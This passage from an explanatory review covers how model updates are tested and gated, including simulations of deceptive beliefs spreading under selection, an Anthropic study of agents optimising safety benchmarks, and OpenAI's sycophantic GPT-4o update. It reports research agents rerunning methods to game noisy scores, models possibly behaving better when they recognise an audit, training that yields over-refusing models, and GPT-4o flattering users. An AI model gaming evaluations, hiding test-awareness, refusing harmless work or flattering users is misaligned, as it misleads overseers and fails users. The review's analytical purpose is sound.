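Blind's good results come from simulations in which most proposals were improvements. They show how much quality the company loses by being cautious when the training method works, but they don't show that it could do without a gate. Compared with Reset, the controlled policies lowered average quality by about 1 to 2 points in these two simulations and prevented a loss of 6 points in the slow decline. Whether they are worth using depends on how likely a slow decline is, which the simulations can't determine.

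### When the reference keeps changing

All these results assume a constant population of patients. Feng and colleagues also simulated models whose quality rose and fell in regular cycles over 100 rounds, with every proposal worse on average than the incumbent. When the incumbent and the candidate rose and fell together, aACP-BAC still made almost no errors. When their cycles were out of step, some candidates looked better for a while and aACP-BAC approved them. It ended with a model about 14 points worse than the first one, which the Fixed policy had kept. The size of that gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped, and the average loss over the whole period was about 2.5 points. The guarantee for aACP-BAC no longer applied in this setting, and never updating would have been better.

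To check for this, the 2021 version suggests that the manufacturer keep measuring every version it has proposed and use the policies only while the versions' quality or ranking stays stable. The company in the running example could do the same by keeping its retired incumbents and testing them alongside each new candidate. This would also give it the results needed to compare a candidate with every earlier version.

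Medical regulators already have to choose a reference version to compare updated models against. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes the approach of China's medical device regulator, the NMPA. If a manufacturer retrains a model on new data, it compares the result with the last registered version. A statistically significant difference in performance counts as a major change and requires a new submission. Minor changes don't require one, so they don't change the reference version. This helps against bio-creep, but a small test could miss a real decline.

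Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without large losses in average quality. They suggest that human experts might do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. The simulations concern diagnostic accuracy in small statistical models, with margins and error limits chosen by the researchers, so the exact figures don't apply to language models. The pattern in which losses accumulate does apply, because it results from the rule rather than the kind of model.

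### Selecting for a test signal

Bio-creep can happen even if the test measures exactly the right thing. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates selection when it doesn't. Each simulated model is a bundle of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value $v$, which is positive if it does good in the world, and a test signal $a$, which is positive if it looks good to an evaluator. In the simplest version,

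$$v = Z_1, \qquad a = \rho Z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z_2$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal numbers. The correlation $\rho$ between signal and value is the validity of the test. At $\rho = 0$ the signal carries no information about value, and at $\rho = 1$ the two are identical.

According to an earlier draft of *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, the simulations use 300 models, each holding 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, and run selection for 100 generations. Each test question activates a random tenth of the beliefs, and a model's test score is the average signal of its activated beliefs. Eicher repeated each configuration 50 times.

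The models for the next generation are copies of models in the current one. The chance that a given copy comes from model $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta F_j}}$$

where $F_i$ is the model's test score and $\beta$ is the selection pressure, meaning how strongly the score affects the choice. With $\beta = 5$, a model that scores 0.2 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be copied. True value has no direct effect on selection. Eicher compares copying to fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint or reusing its data.

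A belief is deceptive if it has a positive signal but a negative value. The share of such beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This is 25% at $\rho = 0$, 17% at $\rho = 0.5$, about 10% at $\rho = 0.8$ and zero at $\rho = 1$.

After 100 generations at $\rho = 0$, the deceptive share had risen from 25% to 34.7%. At $\rho = 1$ it was zero, because no belief can then have a positive signal and a negative value. The final true value per belief rose steadily from −0.028 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.398 at $\rho = 1$. The final test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across this range, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told whether the test was useless or perfect.

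The best-of-N formula for picking the highest score accounts for these numbers. The average of 50 independent signals has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages should be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.41. By the formula, the winner's true value should be $\rho$ times that. At $\rho = 0.5$ this is about 0.2, and Eicher's results ranged from 0.174 to 0.227. Without a source of new beliefs, 100 generations of selection do little more than find the best-scoring model among the original 300.

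This also explains why selection pressure had such a weak effect on the final deceptive share. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 15 made the population settle much faster, but the final share stayed between 19% and 21% over the whole range.

The deceptive share rose from 17% at the start, even though true value improved. Selection for positive signals removes beliefs with negative signals, and some of the beliefs that replace them are deceptive. A rising deceptive share therefore doesn't by itself mean the models are becoming more harmful.

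### Three clusters of beliefs

Eicher's later simulations replace the single distribution with three clusters of beliefs:

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test signal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The test can't distinguish benign beliefs from deceptive ones because both clusters have the same average signal. Selection can therefore favour both clusters over the neutral one, but can't favour benign beliefs over deceptive ones.

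When the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive share was 31.8%. The 10% is the size of the cluster, while the 31.8% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from, so the two are not directly comparable, although Eicher calls the increase troubling. According to the earlier draft, beliefs within each cluster have a standard deviation of 0.5 in value and 0.3 in signal, so about 31% of neutral beliefs and 8% of benign ones count as deceptive from the start.

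Adding these up gives a starting share of 27 to 30%, depending on how the simulation adjusts the other clusters when the deceptive one shrinks. The real increase was 2 to 5 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. With a deceptive cluster of 50%, the starting share was 52 to 55% and the final share was 55.3%. Selection made deception slightly more common at most, and the larger problem was that it did not remove deception.

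### Adding mutation

Selection can go further if new beliefs keep appearing. Eicher adds mutation, which gives each belief in a copied model a 1% chance per generation of being replaced by a random one from the pool. This represents changes to a model between versions, such as fine-tuning or a new mix of training data.

At the highest selection pressure, mutation raised the final test score from 0.698 to 0.962. With mutation, true value instead fell slightly as selection pressure increased, from −0.058 at $\beta = 1$ to −0.083 at $\beta = 15$. In another version, each question activated beliefs with similar content instead of randomly chosen ones. This change had little effect by itself, but with mutation it raised the test score to 0.992.

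Eicher takes this as evidence that even small random changes give selection enough variation to favour deceptive beliefs, but the settings suggest a simpler explanation. The earlier draft gives proportions of 30% benign, 30% neutral and 40% deceptive for these runs, which makes the overall correlation between signal and value about −0.07. The test therefore had almost no validity, and its slight correlation with true value was negative. With such a test, more effective selection will raise scores without raising true value. If the correlation had been clearly positive, mutation should have let true value rise along with the score.

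The validity of a test therefore matters more when a developer keeps training from the checkpoints it selects. A developer that picks once from a fixed list can score no higher on a bad test than the best checkpoint on that list. If it keeps producing new candidates from the ones it selects, it can go on raising the score for much longer while the model gets no safer.

### Changing the test during selection

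In the last set of simulations, the test could change. "Dynamic testing" regularly added questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common. An "improving evaluator" became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, modeled by raising the correlation between signal and value in steps. The combined scenario included dynamic testing, an improving evaluator and mutation.

Eicher compared each scenario with a baseline that had a constant test and no mutation. The table gives the differences at the end of the simulation:

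| Scenario | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic testing | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 | No figure in the main text |
| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Combined | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 | −0.087 |

The labels are corrected for the 18 comparisons Eicher made. After this correction, the improving evaluator's effect on true value had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

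Changing only the questions lowered true value. Eicher suggests that targeting common deceptive beliefs may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts, but the study doesn't test this explanation. The study shows that new questions are not enough if the evaluator doesn't get better at judging the answers.

Making the evaluator more valid reduced deception but also lowered the test score. Eicher calls accepting a lower score "an economically destructive choice". But the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the models became worse. A more valid evaluator should give deceptive beliefs less credit, so the same model can score lower. A developer who improved a safety evaluation partway through a series would need to rescore the incumbent with the new version before concluding that a new candidate was worse.

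Only the combined scenario raised true value and reduced deception while holding the test score steady. The paper concludes that all three improved significantly, which contradicts its results.

Three other scenarios each changed one thing. Mutation alone raised the test score the most, by 0.150. Questions that overlapped heavily in the beliefs they activated raised it by 0.137, and broader coverage of the beliefs made no significant difference. Overlapping questions in effect repeat one another, so a model needs fewer good signals to do well on all of them.

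Eicher attributes the combined result to the three changes reinforcing one another. That is possible, but the study didn't test any two of them without the third, so the improving evaluator and mutation might be enough on their own, with dynamic testing adding nothing. Mutation would matter because, without it, the population may settle on a few of the original models before the evaluator has improved much, leaving little variation to select from.

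In the earlier draft, the evaluator in the combined scenario also had a target correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.90 and improved every 18 generations instead of every 20. New questions arrived every 12 generations instead of every 15, and the test used the broader-coverage design. These differences may explain some of the advantage.

None of these simulations used a trained model. The simulated beliefs act independently and their effects add up, whereas a real model's behaviours interact. A belief also gives the same signal whenever a question activates it, so the simulation can't represent a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Eicher set the correlation between signal and value by hand and did not estimate it for any real safety evaluation.

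## Experiments with acceptance rules and safety benchmarks

Researchers who experiment with trained models, unlike those who run simulations, have to estimate each model's true quality, usually from a larger test or from data not used in the selection. Most of the experiments below measure task performance. The exception is an Anthropic study in which AI agents trained models to do better on safety benchmarks and researchers then checked the winning models in other ways.

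### Peaks that shrank on a larger test

Verma's search agent, which answers questions by looking things up in Wikipedia, scored highest at training step 750, with 66.7% on TriviaQA (quiz questions) and 41.7% on Natural Questions (real search queries). Each score came from about 36 questions. On 500 questions per set, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower.

Neither drop is surprising by itself, since the standard error on 36 questions is about 8 points. But Verma had picked this checkpoint for its high scores, which made a drop much more likely than a rise. If ten independent checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 55.6%, the highest score on a 36-question test would average about 68%. Scores from checkpoints in a single run are less independent, so picking the highest would inflate the result less. The small and large tests may also have differed in ways other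 than size, since Verma's two 500-question evaluations gave different results.

One conclusion did hold up, since the version of the agent that led on the small tests also led in both larger evaluations. A small test can therefore reveal a large difference between training methods and still be useless for choosing between neighbouring checkpoints.

### Why a selection rule needs a floor on usefulness

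A selection rule can also fail when its measurements are accurate. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on several styles of picture and tested them on an unseen style. They saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs, the first at step 0, before any training. One quality they wanted was good calibration, which means, for example, that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

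On the OfficeHome dataset, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error picked step 0 in 94.4% of runs. The chosen checkpoints averaged 2.55% accuracy on the new style, not much better than guessing among the dataset's 65 categories. Step 0 was probably chosen so often because an untrained classifier gives each category a probability of about 1 in 65 and is right about that often, which makes its calibration nearly perfect.

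Safety scores have the same loophole, because a model that refuses every request never gives harmful help. If the company accidentally trained such a model, it would fail none of the 400 prompts and pass the gate. A selection rule for safety must therefore also require a minimum level of usefulness.

Liu and colleagues kept only the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy, then chose among them by calibration and a related measure of probability quality. In 360 runs on two datasets not used to develop the rule, this gave slightly better calibration on the new style than choosing by accuracy alone. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50.

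The floor worked less well for individual runs. Across all 540 runs, 14% of the chosen checkpoints were at least 1 point less accurate on the new style than the checkpoint that would have been chosen on accuracy alone. A floor limits the loss only on the data used to check it. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on that loss from Hoeffding's inequality, but it doesn't apply if validation results influenced the training of the candidates.

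### How TRUST decides whether to accept an update

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a gate for a developer who expects a long series of updates. The gate is meant for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying language model's weights stay the same, but the same test could apply to checkpoints.

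TRUST runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks. If each task is scored as a pass or a failure, the paired difference $D$ is 1 when only the candidate passes, −1 when only the incumbent passes, and 0 when both get the same result.

The gate then combines the differences into a measure of evidence called an e-value, using imaginary bets like those of the Statistical Gödel Machine. After $m$ tasks, the evidence is

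$$M_m = \prod_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 + \eta_i\,\frac{D_i + c_i}{1 - c_i}\right], \qquad c_i = \varepsilon - 2\beta\zeta_i$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the fraction of the money at stake, $\varepsilon$ is the loss the developer will tolerate, and the term $2\beta\zeta_i$ corrects for reused tasks. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent by $\varepsilon$ or more, the money doesn't grow on average, so a gate that allows a 1% risk accepts the candidate when the money reaches 100 units.

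The developer sets an error budget $q$ for the whole series, and the gate divides it among the rounds. By default, each round gets an equal share of whatever remains. With a budget of 0.1 over ten rounds, the first round's share is 0.01, so the evidence must reach $1/0.01 = 100$. If the gate rejects the first candidate, the second also has to reach 100. If the gate accepts the first candidate, the second needs only 50, and if it accepts both, the third needs 33.

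The threshold falls because this budget limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, and each mistake adds less to that share when many updates are accepted. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of making any mistake, so its threshold rises.

A language model can allocate more of the TRUST budget to candidates that look promising, provided it does so before the gate tests them. How well it picks candidates affects how many good updates pass, but the error guarantee holds even if it picks poorly.

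### The tolerance and the correction for reuse

The tolerance has a large effect on what the gate accepts. Gao and colleagues set it to 10 percentage points in their main experiments. If each bet stakes half the money, a win then multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a loss by 0.5 and a tie by 1.056. Ties count in the candidate's favour because they suggest it isn't 10 points worse. An exact copy of the incumbent would pass after 86 ties.

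The company's candidate won 6 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 392. With these settings and a threshold of 100, TRUST would accept the candidate within 113 prompts, regardless of their order. With a tolerance of 1 point and the same bets, TRUST would reject it, because the evidence could not exceed about 85.

A tolerance of 10 points would usually be far too large for a safety gate. A model that gives harmful help on 5% of prompts could be replaced by one that does so on almost 15%, and this wouldn't be an error under the theorem. TRUST also allows bio-creep, because it makes each comparison with the incumbent.

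The correction for reuse is needed because TRUST draws its tasks from one fixed pool and returns them after each round, so later candidates may have benefited from feedback on the same tasks. In the formula, $\zeta_i$ is the chance that the next task has appeared before, and $\beta$ is the strength of the correction. Gao and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, which lowers the tolerance by 2 points when every task is a repeat.

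The guarantee assumes that this correction is large enough, meaning that a candidate at the limit of acceptability looks at most $2\beta$ (here 2 points) better on repeated tasks than it really is. The theory of adaptive reuse doesn't justify such a small allowance in general. In the earlier example, where the company combined 150 lucky features, reuse inflated the score by 19 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the right value of $\beta$ from data.

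### What TRUST achieved

Gao and colleagues tested the gate with two language models on three kinds of task: answering questions that draw on several articles, reading comprehension that requires some arithmetic, and programming. They repeated each 30-round run with five random seeds. The gates used a pool of 200 validation examples, and the final test used 300 others. The error budget was 0.3, so the first threshold was again 100 unless the language model adjusted it.

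They compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on the validation sample, and with PACE, which controls the error in each round separately. They also tried two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate. These are averages over the six combinations of model and task:

| Gate | Final gain in task score (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates that the gate accepted | Largest fall during the series (points) |
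|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, better version | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST cut the share of accepted updates that did not improve the agent from 45.59% to 2.78%. The non-improving updates that TRUST accepted all came from two of its 30 runs. The theorem allows up to 30% of accepted updates to be unacceptable, and it does not count losses smaller than 10 points. TRUST therefore did far better than its guarantee, even on a stricter measure.

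The comparison with PACE suggests that most of this improvement came from using a statistical test at all. PACE accepted even fewer bad updates than TRUST, but TRUST accepted more good ones and finished about 2.4 points higher. The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in total across all their runs, because 200 examples seldom provide enough evidence to meet such a strict limit.

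The greedy gate's final scores were surprisingly good given that nearly half of its acceptances were mistakes. It finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average and ahead of it in two of the six settings. Given the reported standard errors, the average difference could be due to chance. Many of the greedy gate's mistakes must have been small or offset by later updates. The benefit of TRUST is clearer during the series, since the greedy agent's score fell by 5 points on average at some stage. A similar temporary fall in safety could matter if the developer released that version.

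In one setting, Gao and colleagues also varied the correction for reuse. Without it, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements. With $\beta$ at 0.01 the figure was 10%, and at 0.03 it was zero. These results fit the theory, although five runs per setting is too few to measure these rates well. Judging updates on 300 test examples could also misclassify those with very small effects. None of these experiments measured safety.

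### BRIDGE and the retrospective clinical test

TRUST limits the damage from reuse by assuming a bound on it. BRIDGE, an acceptance gate for prediction models, instead separates the data used to choose an update from the data used to judge it. Sunaryono (2026) tested BRIDGE on medical and other datasets. A candidate update might be a different kind of model, a combination of models, or a new diagnostic threshold.

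The gate divides 1,800 labelled examples into three equal parts. It chooses the best candidate on two parts and compares it with the incumbent on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for the comparison. It combines the three comparisons and resamples the results 20,000 times to estimate their uncertainty. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain, the fifth percentile of the resampled values, exceeds a minimum. If the update passes, the gate chooses the best candidate again using all 1,800 examples and deploys it.

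Sunaryono calls an accepted update a false improvement if it does no better than the incumbent on data not used for selection or judging. In a retrospective test on 12 clinical tasks from six sources, a rule that accepted any higher validation score produced false improvements 20% of the time, while BRIDGE produced none. The measure was net benefit, which weighs correctly identified patients against false alarms. On four other collections of data, BRIDGE reduced the rate from 12.5–25.6% to at most 1.7%.

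Random samples of the simple rule's acceptances contained more false improvements than the same number of BRIDGE's acceptances, so BRIDGE did not reduce false improvements only by accepting fewer updates. Most false improvements had small validation gains. When the gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the simple rule's acceptances were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when the gain was above 2 points.

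Sunaryono also calculated 95% upper bounds on the rate of false improvements. On synthetic tasks, which satisfy the independence assumption by construction, the bound is 3.56%. On real data the bounds range from 0.33% to 5.40%, but they apply only to the datasets in the study. The 12 clinical tasks come from six sources, and tasks from the same source are related, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent tasks would. The 95% interval for the clinical reduction excludes zero when Sunaryono analyzes the results by task, but not by source.

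These bounds describe how the gate performs over a population of separate tasks and don't limit the errors in a long series of updates to one model. The update that BRIDGE deploys may also differ from those it evaluated, because it selects the final update using all the data. The clinical test used existing records, so it doesn't show what would have happened to patients.

### Automated researchers that optimise safety benchmarks

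*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes the closest experiment to selecting models for safety. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce a particular kind of bad behaviour. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's code and scores. The agents trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, spending about 30 minutes on each attempt.

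Each problem had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise. They knew the names of the benchmarks and their model's scores but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The gap on each benchmark runs from the baseline, which is the score before the new training, to a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which favours methods that improve all of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, it scores zero overall.

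The table gives the best result for each of the ten failures, along with the benchmark that the researchers held out:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed on the optimised benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pressure from the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
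| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action to gain an advantage | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark the agents had optimised |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | New situations that reward deception |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% | Summaries to check for consistency |
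| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |

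This procedure involves heavy adaptive reuse of the benchmarks. The agents tried about 150 methods on most problems and saw separate scores for every benchmark, and the benchmarks averaged only about 200 examples each. Chen and colleagues also point out that the highest of many noisy scores will be too high.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose three benchmarks have 200 examples each, and the baseline and new scores are both near 50%. The luckiest of 150 equally good methods would seem to close about 11 percentage points more of the gap than it really did. That could explain a good part of the 26% for sycophancy but little of the 82% for deception.

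### How much of the gain survived

The method with the highest optimised score beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, so it is very unlikely that the gains came only from luck or reuse. But beating the untrained model is a weak test, and the study also shows why one held-out benchmark isn't enough.

In a separate experiment on prompt injection, the agents optimised a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the usual held-out benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not optimised. The negative figure means that training made the model worse on that benchmark. Without these two extra benchmarks, the held-out result would have looked like strong evidence that the improvement was general.

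Three larger experiments on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each team of eight agents optimised one benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On refusal benchmarks that a team had not seen, its winner's average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using several benchmarks in the main experiments therefore seems to have been important, although these tests cover only two of the ten failures.

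Chen and colleagues also audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another scores the resulting conversation from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst). For each failure, they audited the leading method that had done best on the held-out benchmark, so the audit was the only test not used to choose the method. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

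For two failures, they audited methods from different places in the ranking:

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the winner closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's audit score and the safest possible score, and 79% of the equivalent gap on the benchmarks. For deception, it closed only 28% on the audit, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the scales differ and the audit judges the worst behaviour in a whole conversation, but the benchmarks suggested much more improvement on deception than the audit did.

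The table also shows that most of the audit gain came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Moving from the middle to the top added little for prompt injection and nothing detectable for deception. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may only be able to encourage a limited amount of general improvement, that the small models may have been near the safest behaviour they could reach, or that the gains may have continued too slowly for this test to detect. The bottom method for deception had a positive benchmark score but made the model measurably worse in the audit.

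Another comparison casts doubt on benchmark scores for ranking good methods. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy and power seeking, but required the methods to be unusual. For sycophancy, the winning unusual method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts, yet it did worse in the audit and barely beat the untrained model. For power seeking, both winners scored 41% on the benchmark, but the unusual one was far safer in the audit. Choosing by benchmark score would have selected the worse method for sycophancy and given no reason to prefer the better one for power seeking.

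### Larger models and human researchers

The chosen methods also worked when Chen and colleagues used them to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. These models improved on the held-out benchmarks, and their audit scores were at or below those of the untrained versions. Each larger model started from its own weights, so the experiment tests whether a training method transfers. The largest had 14 billion weights, so the result provides little evidence about the biggest commercial models.

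For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven benchmark suites, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their final scores.

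Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the humans and agents followed unequal procedures. The humans submitted each idea without seeing any results and couldn't revise it, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts and keep the best. The comparison shows that a cheap automated search can raise benchmark scores quickly, but not that the agents would have better ideas than the humans under the same conditions.

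Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One such rerun reached the top three, but none won. A developer can remove this incentive by retesting the leading candidates on fresh examples before choosing among them.

### Losses that the usefulness floor allowed

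Chen and colleagues tested each model's general knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if its 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score usually had to fall by more than 11 to 13 points before this rule rejected the method.

All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the gate passed all ten. If a developer trained a model over several rounds and compared each version only with the one before it, losses of this size could soon destroy most of the model's usefulness.

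A separate check on refusals had more effect. In the jailbreak experiments, methods that failed the check closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 29% for methods that passed. One rejected method complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%. Without the check, the search would have favoured models that were safe mainly because they refused to help.

The same pressure appeared when agents optimised ten safety measures together on two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. The agents used the Petri audit as their objective, so it was no longer a held-out evaluation. On the 32-billion-weight model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale. The best rejected method scored 48.0 but failed the check on refusals because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed that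 check.

Even the winning candidate probably refused slightly more than the original model. Its refusal score of 1.047 was above the limit of 1.024, but it passed because its 95% interval just reached the limit. A rule that rejects candidates only on clear evidence of harm will tend to select borderline candidates like this one, because extra refusals also raise their safety scores.

### The trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint

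In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. It would be more useful to Anthropic if a current model could improve a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general capability index. The checkpoint had received some training on alignment-related data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's later alignment training.

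Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The two figures are not fully comparable. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, so it partly reflects selection, and the trial doesn't show how much of it would remain on a held-out evaluation. The released model's training also had to cover far more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall.

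### What the held-out evaluations could still miss

The held-out benchmarks used new situations but were designed to test the same cause of each failure. For example, a model may lie because it is under pressure or because someone has told it to lie. Chen and colleagues treat these as different problems, so success on the first provides little evidence about the second. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out examples came from benchmarks that the agents had also optimised for, so any weakness in how those benchmarks measure safety could affect both scores.

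In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations used in the audits and judged the answers. If it overlooked some kind of harmful behaviour, more audits of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. The audits could also miss rare failures. If a model behaves badly in 1% of conversations, there is a 37% chance that 100 conversations will contain no example.

A model might also recognise the audit and behave better during it. In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected models that showed more signs of noticing a test than the original did. This check relies on what a model reveals in the conversation, so a model that recognised the test without showing it could pass.

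Finally, every evaluation took place soon after the training it was meant to assess. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

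## What the release records of AI developers show

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has documented one clear case of approving a model that it should have rejected, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In September 2026 it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in safety tests. The decision to release the GPT-4o update is much easier to judge because only that model reached users.

### How the GPT-4o update passed

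On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considers this behaviour a possible safety problem, partly because it could harm users' mental health.

The update combined several changes to training. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately, then merges them into one candidate. It fine-tunes the candidate on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. One change in this update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early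 assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The candidate then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
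| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Not described, but the update went on to the A/B test, which follows these checks |
| A/B test | How a small group of users respond to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

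OpenAI had to weigh some testers' vague concern about the update against good scores and positive user feedback. It released the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### Whether a larger test would have helped

If 55% of users in the A/B test preferred the new version, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and 0.16 points with 100,000. The larger test would have made the case for release look stronger because it would have left less doubt that users liked the update, as they may well have done.

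The problem was the validity of the tests. OpenAI concluded that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that the A/B test lacked the right signals. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added as a reward. A model trained to earn users' approval will probably earn it in the test too, whether or not it has become safer.

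OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A different test that followed the same users for longer might have helped.

ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users did help in one way. With that many users, someone is likely to notice a fault that no evaluation was designed to detect, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release. But this depends on users describing what went wrong, and counting more users' preferences would not provide those descriptions.

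The expert testers gave the only warning before release. The weight this warning deserved depends on how often they have doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones, for example, their unease would only double the odds that an update was bad. OpenAI's account doesn't include these rates.

### The rollback and the promised changes

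The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The damage was limited because OpenAI still had the old version and because users can easily see sycophancy. A rare or well-hidden fault could have lasted much longer.

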